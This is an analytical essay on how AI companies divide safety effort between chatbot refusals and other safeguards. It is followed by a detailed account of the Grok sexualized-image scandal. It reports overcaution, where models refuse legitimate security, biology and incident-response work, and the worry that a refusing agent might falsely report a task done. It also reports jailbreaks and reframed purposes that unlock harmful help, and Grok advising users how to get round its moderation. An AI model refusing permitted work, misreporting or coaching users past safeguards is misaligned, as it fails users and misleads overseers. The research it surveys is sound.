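The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks these results down by type. The types closest to a change of misuse channel are switching methods, which appeared in 11 of 49 checks (22%), and switching targets, which appeared in 26 of 80 (33%). These are percentages of checks, not of offenders. In the guide's *Appendix A*, the center explains that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and tells readers to treat the numbers as a general guide.

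The two bodies of research can both be right, because they study very different people. According to the center, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, what they already know how to do, and what other opportunities are nearby. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and researchers saw no sign that the robbers had moved on to banks. Career criminals are more likely to switch, and terrorist groups are among the most motivated attackers.

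Among people who misuse AI, someone who impulsively asks a chatbot for a fake nude of a classmate resembles the shoplifter, and someone who runs a fraud operation resembles the career criminal. Opportunity is harder to compare, because moving to another website takes a minute and no travel, while running a model at home takes some skill and a decent computer. The center also warns that researchers can miss displacement when offenders move somewhere that produces no data or to crimes that people rarely report. Misuse of a model on a private computer fits that description, so a study could find no substitution only because researchers couldn't see it.

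In this illustration, concentrating protection on the chatbot is clearly a mistake only if most people switch channels. Suppose that 60 of the 100 attempts come from casual misusers who try only the chatbot, while the people behind the other 40 always find the channel where they can do the most harm. If the company puts all six units into the chatbot, the casual misusers do 240 units of harm and the determined ones do 320 through the image tool. The total of 560 is lower than the 600 from the balanced split. The two plans are equal when half the attempts are casual. If 80 are casual, concentrating on the chatbot lowers the total to 480, which is less than even the more effective version of general work achieves.

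### How well the model fits AI companies

An AI company has no voters, so someone else has to reward it for visible protection. Its users are unlikely to do so. Voters in the model lose nothing directly from more observable defense, but false refusals directly affect users, who prefer full answers, as Zheng and colleagues found. Users can also leave for a competitor, which pushes the company towards fewer refusals. Pressure for more refusals has to come from legislators, journalists, business customers or the courts, and it must be stronger than the pressure from users for the model's prediction to apply.

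The two cases also differ in what outsiders see. Bueno de Mesquita's voter observes how much the government does against each tactic. People who test a chatbot observe how often it refuses, not how much the company spent. A company can raise its refusal rate cheaply by blocking a whole subject, which mostly hurts users with harmless questions. Teaching a model to tell a dangerous biology question from an ordinary one is probably more expensive, and it lowers the refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues find that a model refuses three-quarters of harmless protein questions, which may therefore be a sign of too little work on refusals.

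The public's ability to test refusals also has an advantage that the model leaves out. If a company claims that its chatbot won't help with nerve agents, anyone with an account can test the claim, and the company has a reason to fix any failures they find. Outsiders can't test a claim about account enforcement this way. A regulator that rewards only the work it can check may get a poor balance of safeguards, but it will get some that work as claimed.

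Visibility and narrowness are less closely linked in AI safety than in airport security. Identity checks at sign-up are visible to every customer, but they can cover a company's chatbot, image tool and API at once. A background filter that detects one kind of image is narrow and nearly invisible. Companies can also make hidden work more visible by publishing accounts of it, as OpenAI does in its threat reports. A company under pressure to look careful could add identity checks or publish more reports without making its chatbot refuse more requests.

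General work also covers less for an AI company than for a government. A police force that arrests a terrorist stops that person from using any tactic, but a company that closes an account only keeps someone off its own products. In the illustration, general work at eight attempts per unit removed 48 attempts completely. If those 48 people all downloaded an open-weight model instead, they would do 6 units of harm each, or 288 in all. Adding the 520 from the remaining attempts gives 808, slightly more than if the whole budget went to the chatbot. Account enforcement counts as general work only if the people it catches give up, or if the company passes their details to someone who can stop them elsewhere.

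The diverted money in the model roughly corresponds to money a company would rather spend on things other than protection against misuse, such as faster models or new features. The model requires the company's aims to differ from the public's, which can happen without corruption. Misuse exposes the company to lawsuits and bad publicity, but most of the harm falls on other people, so the company will usually want to spend less on preventing it than those people would like.

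Competition between companies could produce a similar imbalance even without voters. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe two countries that face the same terrorist group. When one country improves its defenses, some attacks move to the other, which then improves its own. Work that weakens the group protects both countries, so each is tempted to leave it to the other. The countries end up doing too little of this work, and one may do none.

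AI companies have much the same incentives. Better refusals at one company may send some misusers to a rival. When OpenAI traces a malware operation and shares the details with its partners, it pays for the investigation and other companies get part of the benefit. If companies do too little of this work, it may be because others share the benefit, not because refusals are more visible. In that case, companies wouldn't investigate more if outsiders stopped judging them by their refusals, but they might if they agreed to share the cost. Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence about how companies set their budgets.

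## What refusals prevent and what they cost

Whether refusals justify their share of a safety budget depends on how much harm they prevent, which critics tend to assume is very little. The number of refusals doesn't measure this, because a chatbot could refuse a million dangerous requests without preventing any harm if the people asking were never going to act on the answers.

### Harm prevented

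For a single refusal, the quantity to estimate is:

harm prevented = harm the person would have done with the answer − harm the person does without it

Many refusals prevent no harm because the person was only curious, was writing a novel, or would have got a useless answer anyway. Others prevent none because the person finds the same help elsewhere and does just as much damage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone planning an attack has a 10% chance of success with a chatbot's full help, 7% with help from a downloadable model, and 4% with only a search engine. Researchers who compare the chatbot with the search engine will find that the chatbot adds six percentage points. But if the attacker knows about the downloadable model and can run it, the chatbot's refusal lowers the chance of success by only three points. If downloadable models become as helpful as the chatbot, refusing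 will no longer lower this attacker's chance at all.

### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that refusals can't stop most misuse, because harm usually depends on what someone does with an output, and the model receives only the request. A model can't tell a phishing email from an ordinary one, for example, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

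The essay finds the same problem in biology and propaganda. A would-be bioterrorist mostly needs to know about ordinary laboratory work, such as how to keep cells alive, so a model could be sure it wasn't helping only if it refused all bioengineering requests. On propaganda, the essay cites research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could ask a strictly truthful model to summarize real news stories, then add the misleading part.

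Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but that wouldn't stop someone from requesting a marketing email and using it for phishing. They conclude that most defenses belong where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they think training models to refuse such requests is important. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured consented, so it can avoid making these images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but added that many developers sensibly refuse them all, since losing help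 with making nudes harms users far less than losing help with writing email.

The correction shows that a model can prevent misuse it can't detect if its developer is willing to give up a whole category of output. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable the category's legitimate uses are. Refusing all intimate images sacrifices much less legitimate value than refusing all bioengineering requests would.

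A model can also have more context than the phishing example suggests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots on questions about planning violence. Gizmodo quotes a refusal in which the chatbot listed the user's earlier questions about revenge on bullies, school stabbings in Europe, a map of a particular school, and where to buy knives in the same city. The whole conversation revealed this user's purpose, although many people ask about maps and knives. Other chatbots did much worse. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97% of them, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. Some of these failures happened because the chatbot didn't use the context it had. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still applies to people who don't reveal their purpose.

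The 2024 essay now seems to understate the risk in biology. It held that dangerous information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the lab work. Weidener and colleagues cite a virology test on which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outscored 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties. If a model can guide a beginner through some of the lab work, refusals can prevent more harm, although most of the beginner's questions would still look like ordinary biology.

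### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, announced the first benchmark built specifically to test whether models help terrorists. The nonprofit graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each test was a single question and answer, with no jailbreak. The questions came in versions that stated a harmful purpose, a benign one such as research, or no purpose.

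The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned about the danger but still supplied the content. Testers judged that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily turn up.

Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research and left the technical content alone. Tech Against Terrorism treats this as a weakness in the safeguards, and it is one when a terrorist lies about their purpose. But some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, and refusing them would be a false refusal. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the model cannot check.

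The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The testers suspected that developers had built their safeguards around the questions they expected. Another likely reason is that a journalist might want similar advice on keeping communications private, while bomb instructions have fewer innocent uses.

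Two of the open-weight models had been stripped of their tendency to refuse, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, leaving these two out would raise the rate of full refusals only from 57% to about 61%. Open and closed models were mixed in the safety ranking. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the stripped ones.

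To check whether terrorists could find the same information with a search engine, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for the prompts, gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how far the models' answers went beyond that. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they also considered whether the model's answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer wouldn't help an attacker. On these weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

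That comparison makes the benchmark much more informative than a count of refusals, but it estimates only part of the harm a refusal prevents. The benchmark compares each model with web search, but someone who is refused may turn to one of the other 26 models instead. A web search limited to a comparable time may also find less than a determined person would find in a month. The test also included no one who intended to carry out an attack.

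The test was also small, covering only English and 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. Each model gave about 90 responses across those 26 kinds and three stated purposes, or only about one per combination. That sample is enough to show a large overall gap but not to rank similar models with much confidence. The organization calls the results a conservative floor because real users can ask again. That description is reasonable for how much a persistent user could extract, but not for how much harm follows.

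The group's incident tracker is closer to a measure of actual harm. It lists over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorism, extremist attacks or other mass violence, and links those cases to more than 70 deaths. It doesn't show how many of those deaths a refusal would have prevented, and it wouldn't include anyone who gave up on an attack after a refusal.

### From red-team hours to harm prevented

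A refusal that takes someone three weeks to get around still delays them by three weeks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses that delay to estimate how much harm safeguards prevent. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

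Experts write a set of harmful requests representative of what such a person would need to ask. The developer then pays a red team to get the model to answer them, and records how long each member takes to get each additional request answered. This gives a curve of time against requests fulfilled. A separate team works out how much time account bans would add, and the developer adds this to the red team's times.

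The next step is to ask how many novices would put up with the delay. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend. The expected harm per year is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The safeguards change *p*(*t*). If a novice needs ten weeks with an unguarded model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting around the safeguards takes another ten, the novice needs twenty weeks to reach the same chance with the safeguards in place.

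The table works this through with invented figures for 100 novices, assuming that safeguards always cost ten weeks.

| Novice gives up after | Number of novices | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the unguarded model | Chance with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 20 weeks | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 30 weeks | 10 | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Expected successful attacks | | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

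The safeguards prevent 2.8 of the four attacks, mostly because people give up trying to get past them. Anyone with ten weeks to spend can still succeed. Releasing the guarded model adds 0.7 attacks compared with not releasing it, and the developer must show that this remaining risk is acceptable.

The method also allows for safeguards that fail suddenly. In one of the paper's simulations, someone discovers a jailbreak that works on every request. The risk then takes three months to reach the developer's limit, because novices still need time to carry out the attack. The hypothetical developer has promised to fix such problems within one month, so it has time to act. This works only for slow attacks, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm.

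They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions cautiously. One assumption that matters a great deal is that novices respond to safeguards by spending longer on the same requests, never by switching to a different AI system. If the 100 novices in the table could all switch to an unguarded model that led to three successful attacks, the company's safeguards would prevent one attack instead of 2.8.

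The estimate also covers all the safeguards together, including refusal training, filters, identity checks, bans, and payments to people who report jailbreaks. To learn what refusals add, a developer would have to run the test again without them. That seems well worth doing, since the result would help the developer decide how to divide the budget.

### What refusals cost defenders

Security workers have to study attacks to stop them, so they ask many of the same questions as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from defenders in a sanctioned US competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused in 12.2% of conversations. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

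The models refused most often on some of the most important tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about analyzing logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of other prompts. But the words alone don't explain the pattern very well. A statistical model that used only these words and claims of authorization predicted refusals little better than chance, while one that used a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning did well. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in overall meaning.

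Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in the competition, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. When the researchers removed those statements but kept the technical request, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a claim of permission may mark the request as sensitive, or that the model may associate it with attackers who lied about being security researchers.

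This doesn't necessarily contradict the terrorism benchmark, where a research purpose made models more willing to help, because the two studies made different comparisons. Tech Against Terrorism compared a good purpose with an openly harmful one, while Campbell and colleagues compared a claim of permission with no such claim. A model could well help self-described researchers more often than self-described attackers, and still help most often when users say nothing about their purpose or permission.

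The refusal rates in the defender study are probably too high. Its software counted any response containing certain set phrases as a refusal, so it might have counted a helpful answer that warned that a technique "could be used" for harm. In a sample of 200 responses, the software found refusals in 50% and human reviewers in 35%. The study also did not measure the consequences of refusals. A student can reword a refused question, but an AI agent defending a network on its own may be unable to, and the researchers worry that it could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

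The Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how refusals can hinder the response to a real emergency. Fortune (2026) reported that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Switching to an open-weight model may have delayed the response, as Cisco Talos says, but Hugging Face says AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Few companies are as well prepared to run their own model, and Cisco Talos sensibly advises security teams to arrange a fallback before they need one.

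Providers can also verify users' identities outside the conversation, so that the model doesn't have to guess who they are. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes two such schemes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Verified security workers get fewer automatic refusals, though bans on clearly harmful actions remain. People in the industry complain that the models may still answer a request in full one day and refuse it another. The head of one security company says such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. The provider then loses honest customers without hindering attackers.

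### How common false refusals are

How often models refuse harmless questions depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5, on several public sets of questions. The models consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the questions in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that sound dangerous. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless questions designed to provoke refusals, the range was 15.2% to 45.2%. Developers have largely solved the old tests, but neither range shows how often an ordinary user would be refused, because most people's questions don't sound dangerous.

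Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Software that searched for refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's rate at 32.8%, but judges who considered the whole response put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave a lower rate than the judges did, 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because the model declined more conversationally. On one difficult set of harmless questions, a filter blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of those false refusals, and retraining the model wouldn't remove them.

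In the protein-design tests, more false refusals did not always bring more protection. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless questions at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.6, which refused 33.3% of them, but both versions refused every question about the most dangerous proteins. The newer version's extra refusals therefore fell almost entirely on harmless work. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless questions from its rate on the most dangerous group. Opus 4.7 scored 0.23, down from 0.67 for Opus 4.6. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, because it refused 81.7% of the dangerous group and only 3.0% of the harmless one.

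One flaw in the score is that refusing the questions about dangerous proteins wasn't always right, since even those described legitimate research. The comparison between the two Claude versions still clearly shows a company's service refusing much more without catching anything more in the most dangerous group.

### Partial help instead of refusal

OpenAI has tried to reduce both kinds of error by basing its safety training on the content of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two wordings of the same question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other because its response depended on the user's apparent intent. Under the newer training, the model should leave out details that would make a harmful act materially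 easier, but it can still give general information or suggest something safer.

During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose full instructions would be perfectly helpful but severely unsafe, so they score 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 scores 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. An explained refusal that offers a useful alternative can also score well, so the model has a better option than a bare refusal when even an overview would be dangerous.

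The researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which used the new method. Another model graded the answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also more capable, so the first comparison is better evidence. In that comparison, the new training improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same elsewhere, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity.

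GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Severity ratings come closer to measuring harm than refusal rates do, because one detailed protocol can do more harm than a hundred vague answers.

The gains in helpfulness come partly from the graders' scale, which gave a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition, so a polite refusal with some safety advice counted as progress. The human reviewers' ratings are more convincing because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's rules. In the controlled comparison, they judged the two models about equally safe, at 90% for the new training and 87% for the old. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30%. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models,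 and none measured what users did with the answers.

Partial help also makes refusal rates harder to interpret, because a test based only on a response's opening can't separate safe responses from harmful ones. After declining to give dangerous details, a model might offer general safety information, as OpenAI wants, or give the details anyway, as in Tech Against Terrorism's 15%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious version of partial help, in which the model refuses the same requests as before but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. That should annoy users less, but it won't help the biologist whose harmless question the model wrongly refuses.

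### Whom refusals stop

Refusals do the most good against people who have little patience, little expertise and no equally good alternative. Novices who want a biological weapon are the clearest example. They need many correct answers over a long period and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong, so delays and missing details both hinder them. But a company's refusals protect against these novices only to the extent that its model is better than what they can get elsewhere. Refusing weapons requests therefore helps most on the most capable models, and much less on a model that is no better than one anyone can download for free.

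People who ask on impulse may also give up when refused, although none of these studies checked whether they do. When someone requests child sexual abuse material, a refusal prevents the tool from making the image, whatever the person does next.

Refusals can do little against phishing, propaganda and much ordinary fraud, because the requests look like legitimate ones. They're also weak against skilled attackers, who need less help and can run their own models. Cisco Talos says state-backed hackers did this after AI companies banned them, though it names no example. The claim that refusals prevent little harm is about right for all these people, who probably account for far more misuse than would-be bioweapon makers.

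In cybersecurity, the harm refusals do to defenders can easily outweigh the benefit. A refusal may stop a teenager from writing ransomware, but it also slows down a hospital's security team, while the professional gang attacking the hospital can use another tool. Verified access is the most promising compromise because it lets a company help the hospital while still refusing unverified users, provided the company can get its models to treat the two differently.

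## Image tools and the Grok case

For critics of refusals, the most striking example of misuse outside a chatbot's written answers comes from image tools. The largest documented failure involved xAI's Grok around the start of 2026.

### From launch to partial block

Grok has a public account on the social network X. A user can mention the account under someone else's post and ask for a picture, and Grok publicly posts the result there. In December 2025, xAI added its image-editing tools to X, which it then owned, so anyone with an account could have Grok alter another person's photo. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* dates the launch to December 29.

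Requests surged after December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), an analysis for the New York Times, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses.

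xAI said nothing at first. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement by January 2. The nearest thing to one was an apology for a sexualized picture of two young girls, which Grok had written because a user asked it to.

On January 8, or January 9 in some accounts, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On January 14 it announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing, no matter who asked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

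The problem continued for months. Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI took down the links WIRED had found. In a lawsuit filed in November, Virginia said its investigators had found Grok's image moderation inconsistent, and that Grok would advise users on getting around it.

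Conger and colleagues report that the number of images on X fell significantly after the limit to paying users, although anyone willing to pay could carry on. This fits the idea that many people who misuse AI on impulse give up when it becomes less convenient. But some may have moved to the app or website, where outsiders couldn't count the images they made, so the true fall could be smaller.

### Counting the images

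The best-known estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that also tested chatbots on questions about planning violence. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of these as sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children.

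Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X, so the totals follow from a simple multiplication:

estimated total = count in sample × 231

This gives about 3 million sexualized images, of which about 23,000 showed children.

A different random sample would have given slightly different counts. For something this rare, the count typically varies by about its square root, which is 10 for a count of 101. Chance will rarely move the count by more than twice that, so a reasonable range is 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children on X after multiplying by 231. The estimate of 3 million is proportionally much more precise, since sampling error alone could move it by only about 30,000 either way.

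The larger total depends far more on the definition of "sexualized". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the definition covered sexual poses and photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would probably count. The group also didn't look at the prompts, so its total includes pictures generated from text alone and edits the person pictured had wanted. The number of non-consensual images must be lower than 3 million, but these data don't show by how much.

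The definition also explains why Musk's statement that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" does not contradict the group's count of 23,000, which includes children in swimwear or underwear. Many people would consider it abusive for a stranger to edit a child's photo to show the child in a bikini, even without nudity.

Sorting the images with an AI tool adds another source of error. If the tool wrongly classed one in 400 of the other images as a sexualized picture of a child, it would add about 50 false cases to the sample, unless someone checked them by hand. It could also miss real cases. Even a careful person can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. The group sampled only what Grok posted on X, so its estimates leave out everything users made privately in the app or on the website.

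The New York Times arrived at a lower total by counting only women. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women. This doesn't conflict with the 3 million estimate, because that figure also includes men and children and the Times figure is a deliberately cautious minimum.

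A third sample covers the days before the surge and its first two days. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. In 53% of them, someone wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini. An AI model classified 2% as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

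That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample. The lower rate would give about 7,000 images out of all 4.6 million, instead of 23,000. Bouchaud made no such estimate, and the lower rate comes from mostly earlier days and a narrower category. But sampling error can't explain a gap this large, so the 23,000 is best treated as a rough figure that depends on the dates and on what the researchers counted.

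Bouchaud also provides better evidence about consent. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster. These figures include people who only asked Grok a question, but the examples are more direct evidence. Teenagers had posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Men then replied with sexual requests about the same photos, and Grok complied. Only 6% of all the images showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

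The 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, an average of between two and three each. Some users may have produced far more, but the average suggests that many people took part. Many of them were probably opportunists rather than committed offenders, and they needed no technical skill.

X was slow to remove the images. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children were still public on X on January 15. Engadget reports that images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

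### Warnings before December

X and xAI had months of warning. The most detailed account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (February 2026), based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator said that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025, and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views.

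Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's usual defense against child abuse material was to match images against a database of known illegal ones, which doesn't catch new AI-generated images. The staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to talk to.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That is alarmingly few for a product that had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The figure doesn't show how many people worked on image abuse, though, because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders had other responsibilities for preventing widespread harm, and three of them announced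 in early December that they were leaving. Neither company responded to the newspaper's detailed questions.

The investigation found that xAI had also decided to allow more sexual content. The company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but had changed that rule by the summer of 2025. Musk was pressing to make Grok more popular and promoted a new measure of success, the number of seconds users spent talking to it. The episode may have made Grok more popular, since average daily downloads of its app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December.

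The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that none of the three annual risk assessments X had produced under the Act mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have thought that Grok fell outside the assessments' scope, but Vergnolle argues that X had to include it because Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it.

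After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to build software that detects abusive content. It also lost Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who had led its research and safety work, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026).

### Investigations, lawsuits and a ban

Governments reacted quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. By early February, California's attorney general, the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had opened investigations. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3, as Branch reports in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (2026).

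The Commission's case is about whether X handled Grok's risks as the Digital Services Act requires. It was still undecided in early December 2026. Vergnolle thinks that if the Commission can't enforce the law in a case involving child abuse images, which almost nobody disputes are illegal, it has little hope of enforcing it on subjects like disinformation.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on November 23, 2026. By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states sued under consumer protection law, so the company's statements about safety matter as much as the images. Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users, and of misleading the public in January about what they had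 fixed. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation and any profits the companies made from the violations. It also argues that limiting access to paying users merely made the abuse profitable.

If Virginia is right, the January announcements were close to security theater, because they reassured people about a block that users could avoid by opening a different app. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* makes a similar complaint in legal terms, saying that "false reassurances" misled the millions of Virginians with accounts on X. No court has ruled on this yet.

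xAI says it acted promptly to tighten its protections and that the users who got around them should face prosecution. It has sued at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. More than a dozen people have sued xAI over images of themselves. The British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making sexualized images of her, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). xAI replies that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy.

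The EU has also passed a ban aimed at the tools themselves. It applies from December 2, 2026, and covers AI-generated child abuse material and intimate content made without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies may not offer an AI system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against making such material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as one example. The law could greatly affect how companies divide their effort, because it makes image safeguards a condition of selling the product.

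Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3, one day after the ban took effect, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. That is too soon to judge the ban. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). Focusing on large platforms is sensible because a handful of companies control the main app stores and advertising networks, while anyone can set up another website.

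Even if Grok's safeguards were perfect, people would have plenty of other ways to make these images. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it. People can also run image models on their own computers. But the surge suggests that Grok did more than attract people who were already using other tools. Its output rose fourteenfold after one celebrity's post, and it's hard to believe that so many people had been using specialist software to undress strangers in images the week before.

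### Why Grok is a poor test of crowding out

xAI was permissive about both text and images, so the Grok case doesn't show that refusals crowd out image safeguards. Showing that would require a company that put a lot of work into refusals and neglected its image tool as a result. From the beginning, xAI advertised Grok as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and its image tool later offered a "spicy mode". There is no sign that xAI's approach to text caused its approach to images, or the reverse.

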